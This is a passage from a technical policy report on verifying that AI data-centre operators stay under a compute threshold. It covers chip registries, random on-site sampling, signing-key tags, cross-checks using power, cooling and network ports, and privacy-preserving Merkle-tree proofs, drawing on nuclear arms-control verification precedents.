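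Huang's description of a supply chain too complicated to track applies to distribution, which is spread over many resellers, server makers and data centres. Production is concentrated in a handful of companies. So a registry should get its keys at the factory and hold each later owner responsible for the chip, because a registry that started with the first customer would miss the transfers that smugglers use.

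Chips already in use are harder to list. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of them, that many lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might never locate some. There are now millions. A law or treaty could require owners to declare their chips, and regulators could compare the declarations with old sales records, but an owner would still have a good chance of hiding a few thousand.

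This problem should shrink over time if factory tracking works. No new chips would reach hidden facilities, so the search for hidden chips would mostly be a one-time task when the system began, and the old chips would gradually wear out or become too slow to matter. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a hidden stock of old chips could remain useful for longer than its age suggests.

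Many old chips that owners do declare won't be able to sign a trustworthy reading. The registry could list them as permanently silent and charge for them accordingly. That would give owners a reason to replace the chips, but also a reason not to declare them. A regulator might have to offer a lower charge for a few years to owners who come forward, and accept less certain totals for those chips.

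## Checking the list against the chips on site

Records from factories, sellers and owners have gaps, but inspectors can test a registry directly by comparing it with the chips in a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that governments could begin such visits immediately if operators gave them access. The inspectors would count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. But an operator could still understate its total by bringing in chips that it never declared, and inspectors have to search for those differently.

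### Start from the building

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 chips in one data centre but has registered only 80,000. An inspector who picks entries from the registry and asks to see those chips will find every one, even if they check all 80,000. No entry leads the inspector to the unlisted chips, even if some are in the next rack.

The inspector should instead pick occupied chip slots in the building and look up each chip on the registry. One in five of these chips is unlisted, so the inspector will probably find one within a few checks. Auditors do the same in a warehouse when they pick goods from the shelves and look for them in the accounts.

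Starting from the registry still helps find listed chips that are missing. If a chip is missing but its key is still being used to sign readings, either the chip is running elsewhere or someone has copied the key and can sign any reading they like.

### Why one unlisted chip is enough

Arms-control researchers worked on a similar problem in the 1980s, when missiles became mobile and hard to count. *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (Fetter and Garwin, 1989) describes a hypothetical case in which inspectors find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. The inspectors can't tell whether the country has exceeded its limit, because they may have counted some missiles more than once.

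Fetter and Garwin propose issuing one tag for each permitted missile. This turns a limit on numbers into a ban on untagged missiles, so inspectors who find one untagged missile have evidence of a violation without counting the rest.

New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia, used a simple form of this idea. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities* required a permanent unique identifier on every heavy bomber and every long-range missile launched from land or submarines. Each country gave the other its list of identifiers, and inspectors had the right to read them on site. The treaty has expired, as Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss in *(Just Like) New START is Over*.

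A chip's signing key can serve as its tag. Finding an unlisted chip proves that the registry is incomplete, but not that the fleet exceeded the threshold, because the threshold limits operations and not the number of chips. The law or treaty would therefore have to make running an unlisted chip a violation in itself, with an exception for new chips that the registrar has accepted but not yet added to the tree. The operator could show the registrar's signed receipt for those chips.

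Tags also make hidden equipment harder to maintain. Fetter and Garwin point out that if inspectors check tags at every known repair facility, a cheater needs a separate, secret one. At the H100 failure rate of one per 50,000 hours, 20,000 unlisted chips would have about 860 failures a quarter. If the manufacturer checked the key of every chip it received for repair, the operator would have to repair the failed ones itself or discard them.

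### How many positions to check

If a share f of the chips in a building is unlisted, n random checks all miss the unlisted chips with probability (1 − f)^n, by the same reasoning as for an exchange's customers. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f).

The table gives the results for 100,000 chips, assuming five minutes per check.

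| Share unlisted | Unlisted chips | Positions to check | Inspection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 | 14 | 70 minutes |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 | 250 hours |

When f, the share of unlisted chips, is small, the number of checks needed is close to 3 divided by f. It hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so 299 checks would also find a 1 percent omission among a million chips. But 1 percent of a million is 10,000 chips, and finding 1,000 unlisted chips in a fleet that large would take 2,995 checks.

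Even if every check finds a listed chip, some chips on site may be unlisted. After 299 clean checks, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the 100,000 chips are unlisted. At full speed, 1,000 chips could perform 7.8×10^24 operations in a quarter, about 8 percent of the 10^26 limit. The regulator could allow for this by requiring the operator to prove that the registered chips performed fewer than 9.2×10^25 operations. After only 14 clean checks, almost 20,000 chips could still be unlisted, enough to exceed the limit by themselves.

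Inspectors can spread the checks over several visits if the operator keeps its unlisted chips in place. Fetter and Garwin give the example of 100 untagged missiles hidden in a large deployment area. Each inspection covers 1 percent of the area and has a 20 percent chance of spotting each missile there. With four inspections a year, inspectors have an 80 percent chance of finding at least one missile within two years. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that random sampling works well against cheaters who need to stay hidden, because inspectors only have to catch them once.

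### What can go wrong with the sample

The table assumes that inspectors choose at random, can reach every position and arrive before the operator can move any chips.

Inspectors need their own map of the building to choose positions at random, since the operator's inventory may leave out the same chips as the registry. The operator must also be unable to predict or influence the choice. The inspectors and the operator could each commit to a random number before either reveals one, and the two numbers together would determine which positions the inspectors check.

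Checking whole servers would save time but weaken the test. The eight chips in a server are probably either all listed or all unlisted, so checking all eight reveals little more than checking one. If 1 percent of servers contain unlisted chips, checking all 304 chips in 38 servers gives only a 32 percent chance of finding an unlisted one. Inspectors would do better to check one chip in each of 299 servers.

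Inspectors must have access to storerooms, workshops and unopened boxes. If half of the 1,000 unlisted chips are in a locked room, the required sample roughly doubles, and if all of them are, no number of checks elsewhere will find them. The sample also has to cover every building the fleet occupies. If the unlisted chips are all in one of twenty buildings, inspecting one building at random has at most a 5 percent chance of finding them.

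Advance notice gives an operator time to unplug unlisted chips or swap in listed ones. If unlisted chips originally make up 1 percent of the total and the operator can remove half of them overnight, the sample needed to detect them rises from 299 chips to about 598. If it can remove them all, inspectors will find none. New START inspectors could read the identifiers of undeployed missiles that were on site when "pre-inspection restrictions" began, so a country couldn't avoid the check by moving a missile afterwards. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that newer nuclear inspection agreements cut the notice for some inspections from 24 hours to two.

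### Matching a chip to its registry entry

An inspector can identify a chip by its key, which is harder to copy than a serial number:

1. The inspector's own device generates a random number.
2. The chip signs that number together with the date and the position being checked.
3. The inspector verifies the signature and looks up the public key on the registry.
4. The inspector compares the entry's model and operator with what is in the rack.

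The random number has to be new each time so that the operator can't replay an old response. A chip that doesn't respond may be broken or too old to have a key, so the inspector should seal it until someone has traced its history.

A valid answer shows that the registered chip signed the number, but not that this chip is the one in front of the inspector. A server holding an unlisted chip could forward the request to a listed chip in another room and return that chip's signature. Fetter and Garwin warned about this in 1989. They thought it would be easy to prevent if inspectors had direct access to the tag, but said that tags read remotely would need to include coded location and time information in their answers. Asking a chip to sign the name of a position doesn't solve the problem, because the chip has no information about where it is.

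Forwarding makes a key almost as easy to duplicate as a painted number. *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) gives the example of a country with 20,000 permitted tanks at 50 sites that adds 10 percent more and paints the extra tanks with numbers already in use. Inspectors who check a tenth of the tanks at two sites have a 1.4 percent chance of seeing the same number twice. With tags that nobody can copy, a visit to one site has a 98 percent chance of exposing the extra tanks, provided the country has spread them evenly.

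The same would happen with chips. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are unlisted, and each forwards its requests to a different listed chip in the building. All 299 signatures in the sample would be valid, and the chance of seeing the same key at two positions would be less than 1 percent.

Measuring the response time wouldn't help much within a building. Forwarding a request to a chip 200 metres away adds about two microseconds, while a laptop needs about 370 microseconds to create a BLS signature. A better method is to disconnect the server from every network and query the chip through a direct cable. The inspector could also switch the server off and request another signature from the same key over the operator's network. If a valid signature still comes back, the key is somewhere else.

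Neither test works if the operator has extracted a listed chip's private key, because a small device hidden inside the server could then respond in the chip's place. Inspectors would have to open some servers to look for one. Cankaya treats guards, access controls and random inspections as essential for this kind of reason, rather than relying on signing keys or tamper-evident seals alone.

Older chips without keys need a different kind of tag. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* revisits the Buddy Tag, an idea from Sandia National Laboratories for cases where a country doesn't want devices attached to its weapons. The tag stays separate from the weapon, and inspectors arrive at short notice to check that each weapon has one. A regulator could similarly issue one secure token for each declared old chip, and inspectors could compare the number of chips in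 a building with the number of tokens. These inspections would also have to come at short notice, because the operator could otherwise bring in tokens from another site.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience checking lists against what is on site. Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check whether the declaration is correct and complete. Baker finds that the older inspection system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes a programme begun in 1993 to get better at verifying completeness as well as correctness.

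South Africa was an early test. It declared its nuclear material and facilities after its safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September 1991. IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) explains that inspectors measured the declared uranium to check whether the declaration was correct.

Checking completeness took more investigation. The inspectors compared the uranium that entered the enrichment plants with what came out, and examined operating records, including electricity use. They also visited places they had picked themselves, such as an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. The balances for two plants showed discrepancies, but the inspectors thought poor measurements might explain them. They found "no evidence" that the declaration was incomplete.

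Six months later, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that by 6 September 1991, ten days before the agreement took effect, South Africa had melted down the bombs' uranium and returned it to the South African agency that later declared it. The country had also decontaminated the weapons plant, about 15 kilometres from its main nuclear site. The Kalahari range had two nuclear test shafts, dug in the 1970s. After studying thousands more records, the inspectors judged that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the main plant could have produced.

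The declaration therefore seems to have been complete on its date, even though it revealed nothing about a weapons programme that had already ended. A chip inspection has the same limitation. An operator that expects inspectors in April can remove its unlisted chips at the end of March. Inspections should therefore take place at unpredictable times during the quarter, and regulators should also check records of deliveries, repairs and electricity use.

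In 1992, inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium in North Korea by examining what the country had declared. According to an IAEA fact sheet, the declared plutonium didn't match the nuclear waste. The inspectors asked to visit two sites that seemed to store waste, and North Korea refused. Its refusal fits Fetter and Garwin's prediction that a cheater would delay or deny an inspection rather than let inspectors find clear proof.

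An agreement on chips therefore needs a penalty for keeping rooms closed to inspectors. The regulator could treat a closed room like a group of silent chips and add the most compute its power supply could support. At one kilowatt per chip, a one-megawatt supply could run about 1,000 chips, which would add 7.8×10^24 operations to the quarter's total.

### Power, cooling and network ports

Some cross-checks cover a whole building without examining individual chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellites and intelligence can show only the broad shape of a country's investments in compute and power from outside its borders. Meters inside a data centre give more detail. No published test appears to show how small an omission from the list they could reveal, so the estimates below use assumed errors for a site with 100,000 chips that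 draws 100 megawatts.

| Cross-check | Assumed error | Smallest omission it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 5% in the expected use | 5,000 chips | Power from an unmetered generator |
| Cooling | 0.5°C in a 10°C temperature rise | 5,000 chips | Chips with separate cooling |
| Network ports | None, if inspectors trace every cable | One server, or 8 chips | Chips on a separate network |

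The main difficulty with checking electricity use is predicting how much the listed chips should draw. A meter accurate to 0.5 percent could in principle reveal 500 extra chips, but a chip's power draw depends on how hard it is working. Suppose 80,000 listed chips draw 40 megawatts when idle and 80 megawatts when busy. A reading of 80 megawatts could mean that all the listed chips are busy, or that they are all idle while 40,000 unlisted chips are busy.

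The signed counters could narrow this range, but the threshold proof hides their total, so the operator would have to reveal it or prove in zero knowledge that it is consistent with the meter reading. A 5 percent error would then be small enough to expose 20,000 unlisted chips, but probably not the 4,001 busy chips that an operator would need to hide in the uneven version of the earlier example.

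The heat removed by the cooling system almost equals the electricity used, because nearly all the electricity turns into heat. Removing 100 megawatts of heat takes about 2.4 tonnes of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. An error of half a degree in measuring that warming is an error of 5 percent, or 5,000 chips. Cooling data are most useful as a check on the electricity meter, since power from a hidden generator would heat the building without passing through the meter.

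Inspectors can find much smaller omissions by counting network ports. In many H100 clusters, each chip has its own port on the fast network used for training, so inspectors can compare the number of connected ports with the number of listed chips. They have to follow the cables, because some ports connect switches or storage, and an operator could attach several chips to one port. Chips used only to answer users' queries may not need the fast network, so a port count could miss them.

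Measuring smaller areas makes the electricity check more sensitive, but operators can evade it by spreading out the unlisted chips. If each row of 1,000 chips has its own meter, a 5 percent error corresponds to 50 chips. An operator could hide 40 chips in each of the 100 rows, 4,000 in total, and stay within every meter's margin of error. Random checks would still work, because 4 percent of the chips would be unlisted and a sample of 74 positions would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

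## How much of the list the regulator must see

Inspectors can recognise an unlisted chip only if they have some way to check chips against the list. But the list also reveals the size of an operator's fleet, which chip models it has and when they arrived. Some versions would also include every chip's location. The list would not reveal which chips were idle, because a registry records who holds each chip, while the usage readings stay hidden inside the proof.

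Operators will want to limit who sees the list. *AI Model Registries* (2024) says AI labs may resist registration laws because secrecy about hardware gives them a competitive advantage. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the question of how corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse a chip registry should be answered before anyone sets one up.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates the risk of disclosure lower. A declaration of how a company uses its computing hardware would contain model weights and algorithms, so the paper considers a declaration of what hardware the company owns less sensitive. A hostile state could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk.

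### Three ways to hold the list

The regulator could hold the full list, hold only a root and a chip count from a separate registrar, or accept a root from the operator.

| What the regulator holds | Who catches a listed chip missing from the proof | Who catches a chip missing from the list | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | The regulator | The regulator, using sales records or inspections | Number of chips, models, keys and dates |
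| Registrar's root and count | The regulator | The registrar, or the regulator if inspectors find the chip | Number of chips |
| Operator's own root | Nobody, because the operator can write a list without it | Nobody | Nothing reliable |

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), comes close to the full-list arrangement. Every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility declared to a treaty body. Governments would give the body 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would count as working until the body certified their destruction. A regulator with a full list can compare it with any other record it obtains. It also has to keep the list safe but, as *AI Model Registries* points out, governments already store sensitive information about nuclear plants and high-risk chemical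 factories.

If a separate registrar keeps the list, the regulator can still reject a proof that leaves out a listed chip, because the list's root and count fix what the proof must cover. But the regulator relies on the registrar to notice chips that were never listed, so the registrar should get its information from someone other than the operator. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry in which chip producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer.

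Inspectors can check the registrar's work by reading a chip's key on site and asking for an inclusion proof. The proof contains the hash of a neighbouring entry, and an inspector with the manufacturer's list of keys could try each one until a hash matched. To prevent this, the registrar should add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

A root from the operator tells the regulator nothing about the real fleet. Since an operator can write a list to fit its readings, operators above the limit can produce a valid proof just as easily as operators below it. In terms of probability, a valid proof multiplies the odds of a violation by

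P(valid proof | over the limit) ÷ P(valid proof | under the limit) = 1 ÷ 1 = 1.

If the regulator thought there was a 30 percent chance of a violation before it saw the proof, it should still think so afterwards.

### Committing now and opening later

A root from the inspected party is useful if that party must commit to it before anyone decides what to check. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) develops this idea in detail for nuclear declarations and applies it to North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites at the start of negotiations. North Korea would have been handing over a list of targets that the United States could keep if the talks collapsed.

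Their solution is a Merkle tree with a leaf for every point on a map of the country. A grid spaced at one minute of latitude and longitude, roughly a mile, has 151,200 points. North Korea would have to declare an estimated 100 to 200 sites. The leaf for each declared site holds a commitment to information about that site, and every other leaf holds a commitment to "nothing here". Outsiders can't tell the two kinds apart, so opening one leaf reveals nothing about the others.

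The process would work as follows:

1. North Korea hands over the root, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper.
2. It freezes production and agrees not to move weapons between sites.
3. It opens the leaf for one site, which reveals the type of facility and its status. Shortly before an inspection, it opens a second layer with the number of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium.
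4. Inspectors visit and compare the site with the declaration. The two countries then repeat steps 3 and 4 for other sites as the negotiations advance.
5. If the United States suspects activity somewhere else, it names the coordinates and North Korea opens that leaf. If the site is in the declaration, it can wait for a later inspection. If the leaf contains "nothing here", inspectors go there to check.

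North Korea can't change its answer in step 5, because a different answer would not match the root. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of a challenge gives North Korea a reason to declare everything at the start. However, if it left out one site and inspectors chose grid points at random, each visit would have a 1 in 151,200 chance of finding that site. The escrow makes it easier to prove that a declaration is false, but the United States still needs satellites or informants to know where to look.

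An operator could make a similar commitment with one leaf for every chip slot in a data centre, although nobody appears to have proposed this. The operator would hand over the root, and inspectors would then choose which occupied slots to check. They would need 299 for a 95 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent omission, and the operator would open the leaves for those slots. In a building with 100,000 chips, the inspectors would see only 0.3 percent of the entries. The operator has to commit before the inspectors choose, because otherwise it could write a list that included those 299 chips and left out others. The same root could then be used in the threshold proof, but it would not cover chips in other buildings.

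### Tracking warheads without revealing how many there are

The escrow is a snapshot, whereas warheads move and need maintenance. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describe a working prototype that follows each warhead over time through a digital "passport":

1. When a warhead moves or undergoes maintenance, its owner adds an entry to the passport. The entry records the time, place, status, parts, operation and staff, along with a hash that links it to the warhead's previous entry.
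2. The owner hides each field with a random number, builds a small Merkle tree over the fields and sends its root to the other country as a commitment.
3. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the change follows the treaty's rules. For example, a journey must take a plausible amount of time, and dismantlement must happen at a designated facility.
4. The other country checks the proof and stores the commitment. At agreed intervals, it picks some old commitments and asks to see particular fields.

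Suppose the United States takes a warhead out of service at Pantex, in Texas, and sends one commitment when maintenance begins and another when it ends. Russia later asks to see three parts of the later entry: the place, the operation and the link, which identifies the earlier commitment for the same warhead. Because the rules require a transport entry whenever a warhead moves, Russia also learns that the earlier entry lists Pantex, without opening it.

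Until someone opens a link, the other country can't tell whether ten commitments concern ten warheads or one. This hides the size of the stockpile, although Perry and Zhukov note that satellite observations could help match commitments to one another.

Making a proof took an average of 32 minutes and 50 seconds, after about four and a half minutes of preparation, and checking one took less than 25 milliseconds. The storage estimate assumes 10,000 updates a day, which would require about 260 machines of the kind tested, running around the clock. Much of the computation comes from using both an American and a Russian hash function, neither of which is efficient inside a proof. The system uses both because neither country trusts the other's standard. Rivals in a treaty on chips might insist on the same precaution.

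In the prototype, owners send an update only when something happens to a warhead, so the other country can't distinguish a warhead in storage from one whose owner has stopped reporting. A quarterly coverage proof avoids this problem by requiring a reading or a maximum charge for every entry on the registry. Neither system can detect an item that nobody entered.

A chip registry could also let the registrar open individual fields. If each entry were its own small tree, the registrar could show an auditor when a chip arrived, to compare with an invoice, without revealing the chip's model or key.

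### Are an operator's records as reliable as a nuclear power's?

Perry and Zhukov take their data from DIAMONDS and AICMS, the databases that the United States and Russia already use to manage their warheads. They expect these records to be accurate because a country that kept false ones could lose track of a warhead, risking theft or terrorism, and because foreign intelligence services might notice that the records didn't match what they saw.

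Pomper, Moon and colleagues, who developed the policy side of the system, add in *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (2024) that warheads exist in a "closed system". Warheads need certified cranes, dedicated vehicles, guards and approved storage sites, so a country that wanted a secret stockpile would have to build and hide a second set of all these.

These reasons apply only partly to chips:

| Reason to trust warhead records | How far it applies to chips |
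|---|---|
| Mistakes are dangerous | Weakly. A lost chip costs about $30,000 and threatens nobody. |
| A second set of records is risky to keep | Partly. The operator needs true records to assign work and arrange repairs, but can easily export a shorter list. |
| Foreign intelligence can spot discrepancies | For large sites. A few thousand chips fit in an ordinary building. |
| Secret items need special equipment | Weakly. Chips travel in ordinary trucks and run in ordinary servers. |

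An operator's need for true internal records could help a regulator find unregistered chips. An operator that left 20,000 chips off the registry would still have to explain about $600 million of hardware in its accounts, and might want to claim tax relief on it. Its scheduling software would also have to send work to the missing chips, so some employees would probably know about them. A regulator could look for the hardware in the accounts, if it had access to them, and protect whistleblowers so that employees could report it.

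Pomper and colleagues calculate that if each secret transfer of a warhead had a 5 percent chance of detection, 14 transfers would give inspectors a better than even chance of catching at least one. Chips give inspectors fewer such opportunities, because a chip may never move after installation. Repairs are a more promising way to find unlisted chips. In a quarter, 20,000 unlisted chips would need roughly 860 repairs. If each repair had a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the chip, the chance of at least one discovery would be about 58 percent.

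The hardest case for Pomper and colleagues is an undeclared warhead that always travels with a declared one, so a single passport seems to account for both. An unlisted chip can be hidden in a similar way among listed ones in a rack, and this is far easier to arrange.

An operator's own database is therefore a poor basis for a registry, even though DIAMONDS and AICMS may be good enough for warheads. A domestic regulator could reasonably hold the full list, since it can already demand commercial records. Under a treaty, a root and a count from a registrar would protect more information, if the other governments could test the registrar.

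### What the proof itself gives away

A coverage proof and the data around it can reveal something about the fleet even if the regulator never sees the list, so it helps to state exactly what the regulator may learn. *A Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Digital Wallet for Humanitarian Aid Distribution* (2024) specifies that an auditor of aid payments may learn only the total spent and the number of transactions. For a threshold claim, the regulator could be allowed to learn only the number of chips and that their total compute is below the limit. If two fleets have the same number of chips and are both under the limit, the regulator should be unable to do better than guess which one a proof came from.

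If the number of chips rises from 100,000 to 130,000 between quarters, the regulator can infer a large purchase. Padding the list can hide the rise. The registrar fills every unused place in a tree of 131,072 with an "empty" marker and a secret random number, so that the hashes of empty places look like those of real entries. For every place, the proof then checks either a signature or that the place is empty. On the laptop from the earlier estimate, 131,072 signature checks would take about 92 seconds, compared with 70 for 100,000. The regulator learns only that the fleet has at most 131,072 chips. *Short Privacy-Preserving Proofs of Liabilities*, a scheme for exchanges, similarly depends on an upper bound rather than the true number of users.

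Padding doesn't weaken coverage as long as the registrar decides which places are empty and the root fixes that decision. If the operator could decide, it would mark the places of its busiest chips as empty. Padding would also require changes to the method that counts distinct entries, because the regulator has to know the number of chips to use it.

Inspections can reveal the number of chips that the padding is meant to hide. Each inclusion proof shows a chip's position in the tree. If the chips fill the tree from the left, the highest position among 299 randomly chosen chips will on average be within about 0.3 percent of the true count. The registrar can prevent this by placing the chips at random among the empty places.

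Hiding the count also stops the regulator from comparing it with sales records. To address this, the registrar could publish a Pedersen commitment to each operator's count, and each coverage proof could show that the committed count matches the tree. The regulator could then multiply all the commitments and have the registrar open only the product. This would reveal the total number of registered chips but not the size of any one fleet, and the regulator could compare that total with factory output. This use of commitments is this report's own proposal and has no published design.

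**The size of the tree.** If the tree doubles from 131,072 places to 262,144, the regulator can tell that the fleet has outgrown the old one. Chalkias and colleagues advise exchanges to choose a tree large enough for years of growth. If the tree had room for a million chips, the signature checks would take about 12 minutes on the same laptop, and coverage would be unaffected.

Boneh and Komlo distinguish group signatures that identify everyone who signed from private ones that hide the signers. In the permissioned vector commitment, the operator hides the bitmask that records which chips signed, but reveals the sum of their public keys. A regulator with every registered key can subtract that sum from the sum of all the registered keys. If exactly one chip did not sign, the difference is that chip's key, so the regulator can identify it.

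A private signature could show that at least 95,000 of 100,000 chips signed without revealing which ones did not. But the claim would no longer cover every chip, because the operator could leave out its 5,000 busiest. The full pass avoids this problem by privately marking the chips that did not sign and counting each at its maximum compute. If the regulator also wants to know how many chips did not sign, the operator can prove that the number is below an agreed figure.

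**Which chips were idle.** Chalkias and colleagues warn that if an exchange saves work by reusing the commitments of customers whose balances haven't changed, it reveals how many accounts were inactive. If chips publish signed commitments to their running totals, an unchanged commitment would likewise identify an idle chip. Using a new random number in each commitment every quarter prevents this and doesn't affect coverage.

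A threshold proof hides the total, which can be commercially sensitive. An exchange that publishes its total liabilities every few weeks, for example, lets competitors follow its business. But a regulator could narrow down the hidden total by asking for proofs against different limits. If it asks whether the total is below 5×10^25 and then keeps halving the remaining range, ten answers locate a total between zero and 10^26 to within about 10^23. The law or treaty should therefore fix the limits in advance, including any stricter limit that applies when inspections cannot rule out unlisted chips. These limits do not change which chips the proof must cover.
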